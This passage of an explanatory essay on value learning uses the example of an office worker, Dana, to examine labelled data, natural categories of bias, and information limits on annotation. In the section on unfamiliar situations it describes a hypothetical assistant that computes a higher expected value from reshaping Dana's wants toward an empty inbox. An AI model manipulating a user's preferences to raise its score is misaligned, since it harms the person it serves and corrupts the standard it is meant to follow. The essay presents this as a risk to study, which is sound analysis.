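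The commenter found this "usefully specific" but raised several difficulties. Neuroscientists can't yet read such models from a brain, and Armstrong admitted that his appeal to neuroscience was close to science fiction for now. Even with a perfect scanner, someone would have to decide which models count. When Dana imagines what her manager wants, her brain contains a model in which staying late is good, but the preference is her manager's. The commenter still called this the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about.

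The objection applies to labelled datasets with little change. A model that reproduces annotators' judgements, errors included, is enough if a developer wants to know how people would interpret Dana's week. To remove the errors, the developer needs something from outside the dataset, such as Dana's own account, because the labels don't show which judgements are wrong.

### Unfamiliar situations

Armstrong thinks people's readings of one another work only in typical circumstances, but his idea of typical is broad. He considers the *Star Trek* universe fairly typical, since its aliens are mostly exaggerated humans, and more typical than seventh-century China. The readings would start to fail for people who could redesign their own minds, or for minds that were part human and part machine. This matters for AI because a powerful system could create circumstances like these.

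An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes how. An assistant that can change what Dana wants may find that doing so scores well. Suppose that serving her present wants is worth 10. The assistant could instead turn her into someone who cares only about having an empty inbox, which it can provide perfectly. If those new wants count as her real ones, the result is worth 100, and if only her present wants count, it is worth 9.5. Even if the assistant gives the new wants just a 1% chance of counting, the expected value is

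0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4

so it changes her. Annotators have labelled plenty of people who stay late, but none whose wants an assistant has replaced, and a model trained on their labels might well describe the new Dana as contented.

This is a strong objection to using today's labels as a permanent standard for a system with that much influence, but a weak one to using them to interpret a week in an office, which is about as familiar a situation as annotators will see. Even in the office, the objection gets stronger as the assistant's plans become more unusual.

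### Few labels or many

In 2020 Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for value learning. In the optimistic scenario, a developer labels a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias, and adds some general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational. An algorithm then forms its own categories of preferences, beliefs and biases and applies them to the vast record of human behaviour. This works if the categories are natural, meaning that biases resemble one another more than they resemble preferences.

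In the pessimistic scenario, labels don't settle what behaviour leaves undetermined. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem quite different from anchoring and from each other, and some biases may be closer to preferences than to other biases. Dana's habit of imagining the worst could be an error that makes her overwork, or it could be part of what it means for her to care about security. A few labelled cases of anchoring wouldn't help an algorithm decide which. Armstrong himself guessed that only a few assumptions are necessary, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

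One reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Dana answers emails until eight but would disapprove of an assistant that kept her working that late, the difference probably comes from temptation, since her preferences are the same in both cases. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a system needs, but it can't detect errors that affect both her actions and her approval. For example, if she wrongly believes that long hours protect her job, she will stay late and approve of staying late.

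Language models have strengthened the optimistic case, because they learn how people explain one another from ordinary text before training on any labelled examples. Models with no special training identified the main value in most of Chetvergov and colleagues' short texts, and they identified more of the emotions that writers reported than human annotators did. In *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, a forum user goes further and expects a superhuman AI to understand such an instruction as intended, because it would understand language perfectly.

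But a model can match people's labels in clear cases without being able to separate preferences from biases. GPT-4's tendency to interpret exhaustion as personal growth suggests that a model can use categories fluently and still apply them with a consistent slant. Even a perfect understanding of "would have wanted" doesn't determine how much Dana should know, or how long she should reflect, before her wishes count. A harder test would use cases like the chocolate bars. The model should sort the clear cases as people do, and for the insulting seller it should report that people disagree instead of choosing a side. Doing this for errors unlike those in its examples would be good evidence for natural categories.

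### What annotators can add to a record

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a system that knows everything Dana would ever do. Annotators usually see far less, and this sets a separate limit on their labels. Suppose half of the people who work late at Dana's firm are ambitious and half are frightened. The record shows whether each of them volunteers to present the team's results, which 80% of the ambitious ones and 20% of the frightened ones do. It takes one bit of information to establish which group Dana belongs to, and the record supplies 0.28 bits on average. If an annotator labels volunteers "ambitious" and everyone else "frightened", but slips one time in ten, the label supplies only 0.17 bits. This follows a general rule called the data-processing inequality:

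information in the label about Dana's values ≤ information in the record about Dana's values

The rule holds whenever the label depends on her values only through the record. Any number of annotators who see the same record can together provide at most 0.28 bits of information about her values. If the record contains only late evenings, and both groups stay late equally often, the limit is zero.

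Yet labels can teach a system a great deal, because the rule takes for granted that the system knows how values and behaviour go together. Imagine a system that doesn't. It thinks it equally likely that 80% of volunteers are ambitious or that 80% of them are frightened, so when Dana volunteers, it puts the probability that she is ambitious at 50%. An annotator who knows which is true, and slips one time in ten, writes "ambitious". The system is now 90% sure that volunteering indicates ambition, and the probability for Dana rises to

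0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The annotator has added no information about Dana beyond what was in the record, but has taught the system something about people. After thousands of such labels, the system will have no remaining uncertainty about the connection and will put the probability at 80%, so another label on Dana's record will not change its estimate. Third-party labels are therefore most valuable for teaching a system to interpret people's behaviour in general. Their value also depends on whether the annotators' theory is right, since annotators who were equally confident that volunteering indicates fear would move the system's estimate just as far in the opposite direction.

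Context raises the limit, because an annotator who knows that Dana's department has just lost three posts can use information that isn't in the door records. But a developer could add the redundancies to the record too, and the annotator would then have no advantage over a system that had already learned to interpret people's behaviour. Acquaintance is harder to replace, since Dana's sister may have heard about the fear in a phone call that no office system recorded.

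A first-person label also escapes the limit, because Dana knows what she was thinking at seven in the evening, but the theorem still applies to it. Her policy includes everything she would say in answer to any question, and the indifferent Dana would say "I'm frightened" as readily as the frightened one, because her planner produces those words whatever her reward is. To learn from the answer, a developer has to assume that people generally know their own motives and mean what they say. That assumption is much safer than any theory of why office workers stay late, but it is weakest when Dana has a reason to hide something, such as when her employer will see the answer.
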